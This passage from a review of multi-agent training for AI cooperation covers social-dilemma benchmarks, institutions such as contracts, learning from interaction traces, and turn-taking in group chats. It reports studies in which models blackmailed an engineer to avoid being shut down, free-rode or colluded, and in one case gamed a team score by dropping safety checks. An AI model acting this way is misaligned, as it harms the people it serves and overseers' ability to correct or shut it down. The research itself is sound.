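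Dafoe and colleagues also separate two problems that Softmax wants to solve together. They take each agent's basic preferences as given and ask how agents can achieve more together. They largely leave out the problem of making an AI system want what people intend. Shear himself distinguishes the capacity to align from actually being aligned, according to TBPN Digest. Practice in many kinds of teams could well supply the capacity, but a swindler also understands other minds very well and uses that understanding to cheat people. In a discussion of *humans are alignment generators*, a forum post about Shear's ideas, one commenter was unsure whether studying swarms helps alignment or capabilities more.

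Shear answers that agents with a strong sense of "we" would recognise people as beings who also want to live and thrive, and would care about them. He says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, agrees this would work in theory but thinks there is no way to achieve it. Human history gives some reason for this doubt. Agarwal acknowledges that cooperative human societies have produced slavery and factory farming, and warns that people may one day be the "vulnerable cooperators" themselves. Softmax's account of organic alignment also requires mutual dependence, but it is unclear what highly capable agents would still need from people.

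By autumn 2026, Softmax was running game leagues for people and their coding agents. Softmax said on its website that skills such as negotiation "carry into the real world", but gave no evidence for this. A good test would be to put agents with long experience of cooperating with each other in a game with people, let the agents earn more by siding against the people, and see whether they do.

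## The view that agents should be trained singly and governed by rules

A developer could also leave groups out of training, teach each model good conduct on its own, and use rules to settle whatever conflicts remain when models interact. People already live this way to some extent. Two strangers can trade without having practised together, because each grew up to be reasonably honest and a court will enforce the contract.

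The case rests on three claims. The first is that good dispositions an agent learns alone carry over to groups. The second is that institutions such as contracts, reputation systems and repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents, so nobody has to retrain them. The third is that training agents together is costly and unstable, and may teach them to exploit outsiders or collude. The evidence comes from separate lines of research, and most of the researchers don't oppose multi-agent training.

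Perhaps the best argument for rules is practical, since a developer can train only its own models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that fine-tuning or prompting models to be cooperative depends on the goodwill of whoever deploys them. If a travel company's booking agent is selfish, teaching a family's assistant to cooperate may only make it easier to exploit. A rule that gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate works regardless of who trained them.

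### Whether good conduct carries over

The best evidence that good conduct can extend beyond the situations used in training comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of their experiments, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of this behavior.

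Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried conversations in which a user had the dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate went back up to 19%. The constitution is Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave. According to Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, this includes being honest and not undermining human oversight.

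Adding documents about the constitution directly to training also helped. Combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, the documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was aimed at blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on larger models.

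This evidence makes the first claim plausible, but none of the tests involves a group. The engineer in the blackmail story is part of a fixed scenario and never learns to bargain back. Unlike blackmail, defection in a social dilemma often isn't plainly wrong. An agent that declines to share an expense may be breaking no rule and doing exactly what its owner wants. A model could therefore stay honest in a group but be unwilling to give anything up for the other members.

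Anthropic's interpretability team is also less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Whether good conduct carries over to new situations seems to depend on the training data, so a developer who relied on it doing so would still need to test the model in groups.

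### Models without cooperation training in groups

Tewolde and colleagues ran such tests with the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In a public goods game, three players each chose whether to put a point into a pot, which grew by half before the players shared it equally. Each point returned only half a point to its contributor, so an individual always did better by free-riding (sharing the pot without contributing). In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price, and whoever named the lower one gained at the other's expense, so both had a reason to keep undercutting.

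The researchers told each of six models to maximise its own points. The five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected nearly every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions.

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, free-ride in public goods games. The newer results suggest that reasoning isn't the only cause, since Gemini 3 Flash also defected with reasoning switched off. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

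However, these models had been instructed to be selfish. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave five models no stated goal and found almost the opposite. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up short of its target of 120 units, there is a probability p that everyone loses what they have kept.

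If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. The group therefore gains from reaching the target only when p is above 0.5.

In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models paid about 20 units whenever the risk of disaster was above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying helped nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9 units on average in that case. When the researchers reworded the prompt neutrally and added that only the player's own payoff mattered, its average payment fell to 0.3, but at a risk of 0.1 it still paid 19.8. Strong risk aversion could explain the 19.8, but not the payments at zero risk.

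A fixed habit that looks cooperative, such as paying a fair share, can fail when partners have different habits. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in every round except the last, when almost all its copies paid nothing, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players were paying exactly what the target required, which left no surplus to cover a partner who stopped early.

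Models also adjusted badly to scripted partners. When the partners paid so little that the target was out of reach, or enough to reach it without help, the best response was to pay nothing, but no model did. The models played 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all of them the best response was to pay the fair share. So a disposition to pay one's share carries over to groups without the judgement about when paying helps.

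Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a less visible kind of cooperation. Moral hazard is an economist's term for the problem that arises when people must make an effort that benefits others, who cannot easily observe it. In the study, two agents each have a case with a hidden unsafe option that only the other agent can uncover. An agent can do a small task of its own, worth 0.35, or skip it and take a 0.10 penalty to check its partner's case and post an anonymous warning. If both agents check and use the warnings, each ends up with 0.55, so checking is better for the team.

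GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every episode and Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%. But twelve of the eighteen models succeeded in fewer than 2%, while random choices would have succeeded in about 12%. Some of them failed for reasons other than selfishness. Mistral NeMo, for instance, gave its answers in a valid format only 7% of the time.

In a simpler version, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied α, the agent's own share of the reward for team success. If k is the cost of checking, checking pays for the agent when:

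α > 0.35 + k

With k at 0.10, an agent gains by checking only if it receives more than 45% of the team's reward. Sol followed this rule closely, never checking when its share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it calculated the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

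Yet in the full game Fable 5 checked only 27% of the time, and its teams never succeeded. Formatting errors probably explain some of the difference, since only about half of its answers there were valid. Even so, a model's willingness to help in an isolated decision was a poor predictor of what it did in a longer interaction, which counts against inferring group behaviour from tests of single agents.

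### Changing the game instead of the agent

Sol's behaviour offers more support for institutions. It began checking for its partner as soon as checking benefited it, without retraining. Institutions such as contracts similarly change what an agent can gain. Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of institution to their games and had every combination of models play. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common.

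| Institution | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability and see recent moves | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, but players see a partner's recent record | 0.32 | – |
| Fuller reputation | Players also see how a partner's earlier partners behaved | 0.23 | – |
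| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with published rules choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, shows how a contract works. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. Against a cooperator, a player now earns 5 − 3 = 2 points by defecting, instead of 5, and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player earns 1 point by defecting and 3 by cooperating, instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

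A mediator needs no payments. It could promise to cooperate for both players if both hand over the decision, and to defect for a player who hands it over alone. Handing over the decision is then never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also hands it over.

The agents had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group voted. One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents usually recognised and accepted it. So models with no special training in cooperation can write workable rules for simple games.

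Selection drove out the more cooperative models when there were no institutions, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it pushed the population almost to full cooperation, because the models that gained most were those that cooperated with each other. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in their game without any such institution, and the outcome depended on the size of the population. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a risk of 0.9, groups formed this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured the model that reliably contributed its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

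Reputation did much less well than the other institutions. This is a serious gap because reputation is the obvious institution for large numbers of agents that seldom meet twice. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the fuller version of reputation can in principle support complete cooperation among selfish agents if further rounds are likely enough. In practice, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. They also did worse when they had more information about the past.

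This result counts against the idea that institutions make training unnecessary. A reputation system works only if agents reward good records, and these models had not learned to do so. Their developers might be able to teach them this with ordinary examples and explanations, but practice with changing partners seems at least as natural.

Contracts had a different weakness in that they could divide the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under them, more than it would have received from full cooperation, because contracts move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged only 0.56. The gaps varied widely between games, but people whose agents negotiate badly could easily end up with little of what cooperation produces.

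### The costs of training agents together

Multi-agent training is more complicated than training one model. There are 36 ways to fill the two seats of a game from six models, and 46,656 ways to fill six seats, so a developer can cover only a small part of what a model might meet. The partners may also change while the model learns. Experiments also show that self-interested learners easily settle into defection.

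The risk of learning the wrong lesson is easier to demonstrate. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own scored attempts and rewrites its instructions, to improve performance in the checking game. The team success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of opportunities in which it checked its partner's case fell from 51% to almost zero. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always unsafe, so it chose the next best.

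Malenfant had deliberately built that pattern into the game. When he removed it, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. With its original instructions, the same model succeeded in 89% of episodes when the pattern was removed and 100% when it was reversed. Optimising for the team's result had made the model worse at protecting its partner when the danger was somewhere unexpected.

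This is a good argument against rewarding only a team's final score, but a model trained alone can learn shortcuts too. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, was also a better form of group training. It gives agents sets of episodes that look identical but hide different dangers, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It rewards checking only when checking improves the outcome in every version. Models optimised this way kept checking when the pattern changed, although the smaller ones still often failed to act on warnings.

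Simple imitation also helped some models. The team success rate of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, rose from 1% to 65% after training on scripted examples of agents checking, warning and responding to warnings. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to check about three quarters of the time, but its teams still almost never succeeded. The examples came from a group task, but the agents did not learn simultaneously, so developers may be able to avoid much of the cost and instability of joint training while still using data from groups.

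### Agents with different owners

Institutions are easiest to set up when one company owns all the agents, because it can write the contract, watch what each agent does and move the rewards around. But that company also has the least need for institutions, because it can retrain its agents.

In CoopEval, the researchers' software recorded every move and made sure every payment went through. When agents have different owners, someone else has to do this work. Suppose a family's assistant and a travel company's booking agent agree that the company will pay a penalty if its agent hides a cancellation fee. Someone must hold the money, find out whether the fee was hidden, and settle any disagreement between the owners. A marketplace that both use could do this, and might want to if honest dealing attracts customers, but it might also be lenient with its largest sellers.

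Tewolde and colleagues point out that repetition needs no enforcer. It does, however, require agents to recognise each other, and an owner whose agent has behaved badly could give it a new name. If models keep treating partners without a record better than partners that have just cooperated, renaming might benefit even agents that have behaved well. Reputation systems would therefore need a way to tie an agent to its owner, which no single developer can provide.

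Enforcement can also sustain collusion, which Tewolde and colleagues worry about too. A contract that penalises defection would hold a price-fixing agreement together as firmly as a useful one. So the worry that joint training teaches collusion gives no clear reason to prefer institutions, unless someone who represents the people outside an agreement has a say in whether the institution enforces it.

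Some kinds of cooperation are also very hard to put in a contract. Nobody can penalize an agent for skipping a check that nobody could see. In the checking game, the warnings were anonymous and the team's result did not reveal who had made the effort. The owners could give one agent a larger share of the team's reward, but the shares have to add up to one, so the others would get less. With two agents and equal shares, checking is no longer worthwhile for either agent once it means giving up more than 0.15, although the team still gains from it up to 0.30. Between those two values, a selfish agent will do its own small task instead, so the team depends on having agents that would check anyway.

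## Whether models learn more from interactions than from experts working alone

Malenfant's scripted examples improved some models' teamwork without any joint training, and developers could try the same with records of groups. But those records contain many bad moves, and developers could instead use examples from an expert who gets everything right. The case for group data depends partly on whether models learn something from mistakes and corrections that they wouldn't learn from the expert's examples.

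In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) tested whether models learn more from interactions than from experts working alone. A conversation in ordinary language differs from an expert's answer in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. They instead used paths across a grid, where they could control exactly what the expert and the novice knew.

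### A novice who ignores hazards

The grid is 20 by 20 cells and has one to four rectangular blocks of penalty cells. An agent moves one cell at a time from a start to a goal. It gets +100 for reaching the goal, −20 for each move into a penalty cell and −1 for any other move. The best path is usually the shortest one that goes around the blocks.

Software plays both the expert and the novice. The expert knows all the rewards and takes the best path. The novice knows where the goal is but ignores the costly cells, so it takes the shortest path. In an interaction trace, the novice starts alone, and the expert takes over after the novice has spent two moves in a row in costly cells. If the novice's path misses the costly cells, the expert never steps in.

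Suppose the start is in row 5, column 2, and the goal is in row 5, column 10. A costly block covers columns 5 to 8 of rows 3 to 5.

- **Expert alone:** It drops to row 6, passes the block and comes back up. That takes ten moves, nine of them at −1, so the total is 100 − 9 = 91.
- **Novice alone:** It goes straight along row 5. Of its eight moves, four are costly and three are ordinary, so the total is 100 − 80 − 3 = 17.
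- **Interaction:** The novice makes two ordinary moves and then two costly ones, which bring it to column 6. The expert takes over, steps down to row 6 and reaches the goal in six moves. The total is 100 − 40 − 7 = 53.

The researchers wrote out each journey as a start, a goal and a sequence of cells and moves. They then trained small networks, built like language models with about 17.6 million parameters, on 100,000 such sequences. For each of ten grids, they trained one model on expert traces and another on interaction traces. The models had no map or rewards, so they had to learn the layout and the right behaviour from the sequences alone.

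### Recovering from hazards without avoiding them

Each model then had to write out paths for start and goal pairs that were not in its training data, in three tests of 320 pairs each. In the safe test, the novice's path avoided every costly cell, so the expert would have taken the same path. In the hazardous test, the novice's path ran through a costly block. In the recovery test, the path started inside one. Yu and colleagues measured how often each model produced exactly the expert's path, and how often it at least reached the goal by legal moves.

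Both kinds of model did well on the safe test. On the hazardous test, models trained on expert traces generally went around the blocks. Models trained on interactions reached the goal but did not learn to avoid the hazardous cells. On the recovery test, the expert-trained models failed to produce legal paths, while the interaction-trained models found the best path in some cases and a legal path in more cases.

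Imitation explains both failures. The novice always moves first in an interaction trace, so the trace usually begins with a straight walk towards the goal, through any hazards on the way. The correction comes later, and learning to predict the next move doesn't teach a model to make the correction sooner. A model trained on expert traces has no examples of how to get out of a hazard, because the expert avoids hazards and the researchers never started it inside one.

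This raises a doubt about whether the recovery result depends on interaction. Suppose the researchers had placed the expert in badly blocked positions and recorded how it got out. Those traces would involve only one party, and they might teach recovery just as well. Robotics researchers already use a related method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. Models may simply need examples of a bad situation followed by a good response. Interaction is one way to get such examples, and its practical advantage is that novices find the bad situations without anyone having to list them in advance.

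### Labelling who acted

In a further study, Yu and colleagues labeled the traces to show whether the novice or the expert was in control. Interaction traces began with a novice label, and an expert label appeared where the expert took over. Traces of the expert alone began with the expert label. The labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models had to learn their meanings from the paths that followed them. At test time, the researchers could put the expert label before the path to cue the model to continue as the expert would.

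The labels made a large difference. In one dataset, only 500 of the 100,000 traces (0.5%) showed the expert working alone. Models trained with labels and given the expert cue at test time produced the expert's exact path on hazardous journeys about 30% of the time, while models trained without labels almost never did. The models without labels improved only in proportion to the share of expert traces, as one would expect if they copied sources about as often as those sources appear in the training data.

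The labelled models failed entirely when the researchers left out the cue, because they had come to depend on it. Hiding some of the labels at random during training reduced this problem. Without a cue, models trained this way did as well as unlabelled ones, and with a cue they still did better.

A labelled mixture of good and bad behaviour might have been enough to produce this result, without any corrections. To check, the researchers replaced the interaction traces with traces of the novice alone and kept the number of expert traces the same. Interaction data did better when expert traces made up 5% of the data or less. Above that, the novice's uncorrected traces were just as useful. Interaction traces are about 6% longer, so the researchers also compared datasets of the same total length, and interaction data kept its advantage.

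Corrections can therefore partly make up for a shortage of expert examples. In the 0.5% dataset, the expert label appears mostly on escapes from costly cells, which apparently helps the model infer how the expert behaves elsewhere. Complete expert paths show that behaviour more directly once there are enough of them. Yu and colleagues note that expert-only data are scarce for many specialised tasks, so the low end of the range may be the realistic one. The 5% threshold comes from one kind of puzzle and may not apply to language.

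The result about labels is probably the more useful one for developers, who could add labels to records of group conversations. In the forum thread about restarting a server, a label showing who maintains the server could help a model learn whose advice to follow. Developers might derive such labels from job titles, reputation scores or records of whose advice worked. All of these are sometimes wrong, and the researchers tested missing labels but not false ones. If confident amateurs were often labeled as experts, a model might learn to imitate them whenever somebody asked for an expert.

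The grid also leaves out much of what people mean by interaction. The novice never objects or asks why, and it learns nothing from the correction. Both characters have the same goal, so the experiment cannot show whether a model learns from traces to handle conflicting interests.

### A simulated society of language models

Earlier work had trained language models on much richer interactions, but with less control over what caused the improvement. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, argued that people learn values from how others react to them, while language models learn in isolation. They built three societies of 100 agents, using a different OpenAI model for each society: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4.

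The agents discussed 9,662 questions that raise social concerns, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. Each discussion had four steps:

1. One agent drafts an answer, keeping it consistent with what it has said before.
2. Some of the other agents rate the draft and explain their ratings.
3. The first agent revises its answer in the light of this feedback.
4. An observer, played by ChatGPT, rates the draft and the revision for how well they fit social values and how engaging they are.

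The researchers turned these records into 169,000 training examples of three kinds. Imitation examples contain several rated answers to the same question. Self-critic examples teach the model to write feedback on an answer. In realignment examples, the prompt includes a bad answer, and the model has to write feedback and then a better answer. The researchers called the full training method Stable Alignment.

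For the imitation and realignment examples, training reduces this quantity:

L = L_best + λ · Σᵢ max(0, L_best − Lᵢ + (r_best − rᵢ) · M)

L_best measures how unlikely the model is to write the top-rated answer, and Lᵢ measures the same for a lower-rated answer i. The r terms are the ratings, and λ and M are constants. Reducing the first term makes the best answer more likely. The second term is zero only when each worse answer is less likely than the best one by a large enough margin. This margin grows with the difference in ratings, so training pushes harder against a terrible answer than a slightly worse one.

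The starting model was Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA with some training in following instructions. Human raters scored answers on a scale of 1 to 10. For the adversarial test, the researchers added a bad answer to the end of each question.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 |
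| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

DPO and RRHF are other methods of learning from better and worse answers. Both used data from the same simulated societies, so the table compares ways of using interaction data and cannot show whether that data is better than an expert's solo answers. The large gain on adversarial questions also has a simpler explanation than social learning, which is that the model had practised almost exactly the same task. Realignment examples and the adversarial test both put a bad answer in the prompt.

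A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether the other agents mattered. Liu and colleagues generated training data from a simulation with only one agent. The score on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 7.35 to 7.22, so the lone agent's data accounted for about 93% of the improvement over Alpaca. On a test of resistance to toxic prompts, the score fell from 13.7 to 11.5, compared with 10.6 for Alpaca, so the lone agent's data accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The pattern was similar with the newer LLaMA-2.

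So most of the benefit on ordinary questions seems to have come from imitating a capable model, while the society helped more with toxic prompts. Even for toxic prompts, the experiment does not show that several parties were necessary. Liu and colleagues explain that the lone agent had no opportunity to improve during the simulation, so removing its peers also removed the feedback and the revised answers. Testing a lone agent that criticised and rewrote its own drafts would have separated the effect of having peers from the effect of feedback and revision.

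The peers within each society were fairly similar. They ran on the same model, and their instructions defined a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, so much of what the trained model learned about good conduct was already in the instructions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a mostly theoretical study of how agents learn to resolve conflicts between objectives, makes the related point that an agent that matches what its environment rewards is aligned only if the environment rewards appropriate conduct.

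*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Social Simulation* describes a later system, MATRIX, in which one language model plays everyone a user's request might affect, so that it can consider the social consequences before answering. If this works about as well as a society of separate agents, developers may need multiple points of view more than multiple agents.

### Copies that debate

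A model can improve by training on its own best answers, but the gains soon run out. To address this, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Multiagent Finetuning* to train several copies of a model on a debate between them.

Each copy first answers a problem alone. The copies then read each other's answers and revise their own, and the method treats the majority's final answer as correct. Some copies specialise in first answers and train on the ones they wrote that match the majority answer. Others specialise in criticism and train on exchanges that they ended with the majority answer, including some that they began with a wrong one. Like the recovery traces in the grid, these last examples show a mistake followed by a correction.

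Because each copy learns from its own part in the debate, the copies become less alike. Over five rounds of training, the method raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 58.8% to 66.0% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The accuracy of Mistral, another open model, rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the researchers trained a single model instead, its accuracy stopped rising after one round and then fell, as its answers became less varied. Giving each copy a distinct identity label without fine-tuning it did not produce comparable gains.

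Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to this variety, which seems right. If so, the copies were useful mainly because they made different mistakes and found different solutions. A developer might get some of the same variety in other ways, such as training a single model on solutions from several sources. The method also produces a team of models, which takes more memory and computing power to run than one model.

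In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) trained one model on debates between copies of itself. Three copies debated for two rounds, and the model then learned to prefer the reasoning that led to the majority answer over the reasoning that led to a minority one. No human or program supplied the correct answers, but the results were about as good as those from training with correct answers.

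Training models to tell majority reasoning from minority reasoning worked much better than training them to imitate the majority, an approach the researchers took from Subramaniam and colleagues. Debates between copies of Llama-8B reached 59.7% on MATH after the first kind of training and 34.1% after imitation, compared with 32.8% without training. The comparison isn't quite fair to Subramaniam and colleagues' method, because the copies here did not specialise. But it suggests that poor reasoning is valuable in training if the model can tell that it is poor, much as labels made the novice's paths useful in the grid.

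The researchers also compared debate with a simple vote among answers that the copies had written independently. Using similar training methods, they measured how many percentage points each model gained when working alone on MATH:

| Model | After training on votes | After training on debates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3B | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Phi-4B | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-8B | 3.7 | 17.1 |

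This is fairly good evidence that debate improves the signal, but the debating copies also had a second attempt at each problem, which might have helped even without peers. With a different algorithm, training on votes raised the smallest model's score by 18.0 points, slightly more than debate did.

A narrower comparison kept the debates but removed the other copies' arguments from the training examples. Including the arguments raised the accuracy of the final vote on school-level word problems by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three models. The arguments therefore helped, but most of the improvement had other causes.

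### Dialogues with one author

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a single language model solve problems by writing a conversation between characters with different personalities and expertise. They also generated ordinary solutions in a single voice to the same problems. Both sets reached the correct answers. They fine-tuned small models on one set or the other, then used reinforcement learning to train them on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

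The models improved faster if they had first trained on the conversations. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model solved about 38% of the puzzles if it had trained on conversations and 28% if it had trained on monologues. A Llama model trained on conversations reached 40% after 150 steps, while one trained on monologues levelled off at around 18%. A Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up. It also began to question itself and consider opposing views, although the researchers rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

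These results weaken the case that interaction data helps because several parties took part. One model wrote all the conversations, so the benefit must come from how they set out the reasoning, with one speaker proposing an approach, another finding the flaw, and the two then trying something else. An expert working alone might produce equally good training data by writing down false starts as well as the final solution.

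In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) had found something similar with far more text. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to turn mathematical web pages into conversations, then continued pretraining a smaller model on those conversations. On a test of school-level word problems, the smaller model scored 13.0% after training on the original pages and 11.7% after training on pages the large model had only rephrased. After training on the conversations, it scored 4.8 to 12.8 points higher than with the original pages, depending on the conversation style.

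More data cannot explain this, since every model trained on the same number of tokens. The rephrased pages also make it unlikely that the larger model's writing alone was enough. The researchers tried conversations between two students, two professors, a teacher and a student, and a layperson and a know-all, among others. They concluded that good training data required a gap in knowledge between the speakers.

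Yu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their grid, where corrections happen only because the expert knows something the novice does not. In mathematics, a capable model can invent both the confused student and the patient teacher. This is much harder when the missing knowledge is specific to a group, such as why a proposed fix will break the billing page. A model can write a colleague's objection to the fix, but it will be a guess unless the model already knows how the billing page works.

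## Learning when to speak and how to fit in from group conversations

Suppose a model knows that the programmer's fix will break the billing page. In a group chat, it still has to decide whether to say so, because a colleague may be about to. A one-to-one assistant never faces this decision. The model also has to work out whether anybody is talking to it, whom to answer, and what this group considers appropriate. An expert's solo answers contain almost no evidence about any of this, so the case for multi-party data should be strongest here.

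### Working out whose turn it is

When two people talk and one stops, the other speaks next. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) points out that in a group, several people could speak next, and that silence is a poor cue that a turn has ended because people tend to pause longer within a turn than between turns.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models on recordings of four-person design meetings. After each utterance, both had to identify whom the speaker was addressing and predict who would speak next, without access to what followed. They could name several candidates for the next speaker, so the last column combines the share of names that were right with how often the right person was among them. Random guessing would score 25 on this combined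 measure.

| | Addressee (% correct) | Whether the speaker changes (% correct) | Next speaker (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6 | 75.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound and video | 61.4 | 69.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 59.6 | 69.5 | 64.8 |

The people were not native English speakers, which may have lowered their scores. Models seem to predict the next speaker well because they make good use of the earlier conversation. Without it, Gemini's score fell from 57.7 to 25.7.

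They make less use of what they see. On a larger set of meetings, telling the text model Qwen3-14B where the speaker was looking raised its next-speaker score from 51.1 to 67.7. Meeting transcripts don't record where the speaker is looking, so a developer who trains on them loses one of the best cues to who speaks next. Typed chats don't have this problem, because their members can't see each other.

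Models also tend to settle on one participant when several could plausibly speak next, according to *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Stating the rules of turn-taking reduced this bias.

### Taking labels from human conversations

Developers can create training data for an assistant from records of who spoke next in group conversations. In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of design meetings, company earnings calls and the sitcom *Friends*. At the end of each utterance, they labelled each listener "speak" if that person spoke next and "silent" otherwise. This gave them 120,160 examples without anybody having to judge what the listener should have done. They also marked cases where others had mentioned the listener without expecting a reply.

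Bhagtani and colleagues tested eight models, most of which spoke far too often before fine-tuning. When people in the meetings mentioned the listener without addressing them, Mistral-7B correctly chose silence only 8% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 62%. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "speak" and "silent" examples, rose from 49% (about chance) to 72%. The researchers conclude that developers have to train models explicitly to judge when to speak.

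Three people who judged 360 of the *Friends* examples averaged 64%, and five of the six fine-tuned models scored higher than that on the full *Friends* test. This doesn't show that the models have better conversational judgement than people, because a model can score well by learning how the writers shared out the lines. The label records only who spoke next in the script, even if someone else could have spoken just as naturally. An assistant also has a different role from a sitcom character, who may speak because the scene needs a joke.

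### Writing conversations that include an assistant

None of those transcripts has an AI participant, so other researchers have used language models to write conversations that do. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions on Yahoo! Answers. For each question, Llama 3 8B generates a setting and selects one of five reasons for an assistant to step in, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. It then writes a discussion among two to six people in which an assistant called Nexus speaks exactly once. In one example, a group wonders why the US emergency number is 911, two members credit the *Titanic*, and Nexus corrects them.

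Patel and colleagues trained the same model to produce a special token whenever Nexus should stay silent. The share of these turns it got right rose from 81.7% to 96.6%. But a model that never spoke would score 100% on this measure, and they did not report how often theirs stayed silent when it should have spoken.

Nama and colleagues measured both errors. They built their When2Speak dataset in four stages:

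1. They selected 16,000 questions from Yahoo! Answers, each with its best answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini described the kind of people who might discuss each question, and picked one of DiscussLLM's five reasons for an assistant to step in.
3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a discussion of at least 20 exchanges, with a randomly chosen style, tone and number of speakers. The prompt told it to have the assistant speak one to three times and to mark the assistant's silences with a token. It also set how people would react to the assistant, for example by disputing its point or ignoring it.
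4. The researchers cut the discussions into windows of up to eight messages and attached the assistant's next decision, to speak or stay silent, to each one. This gave 216,799 examples.

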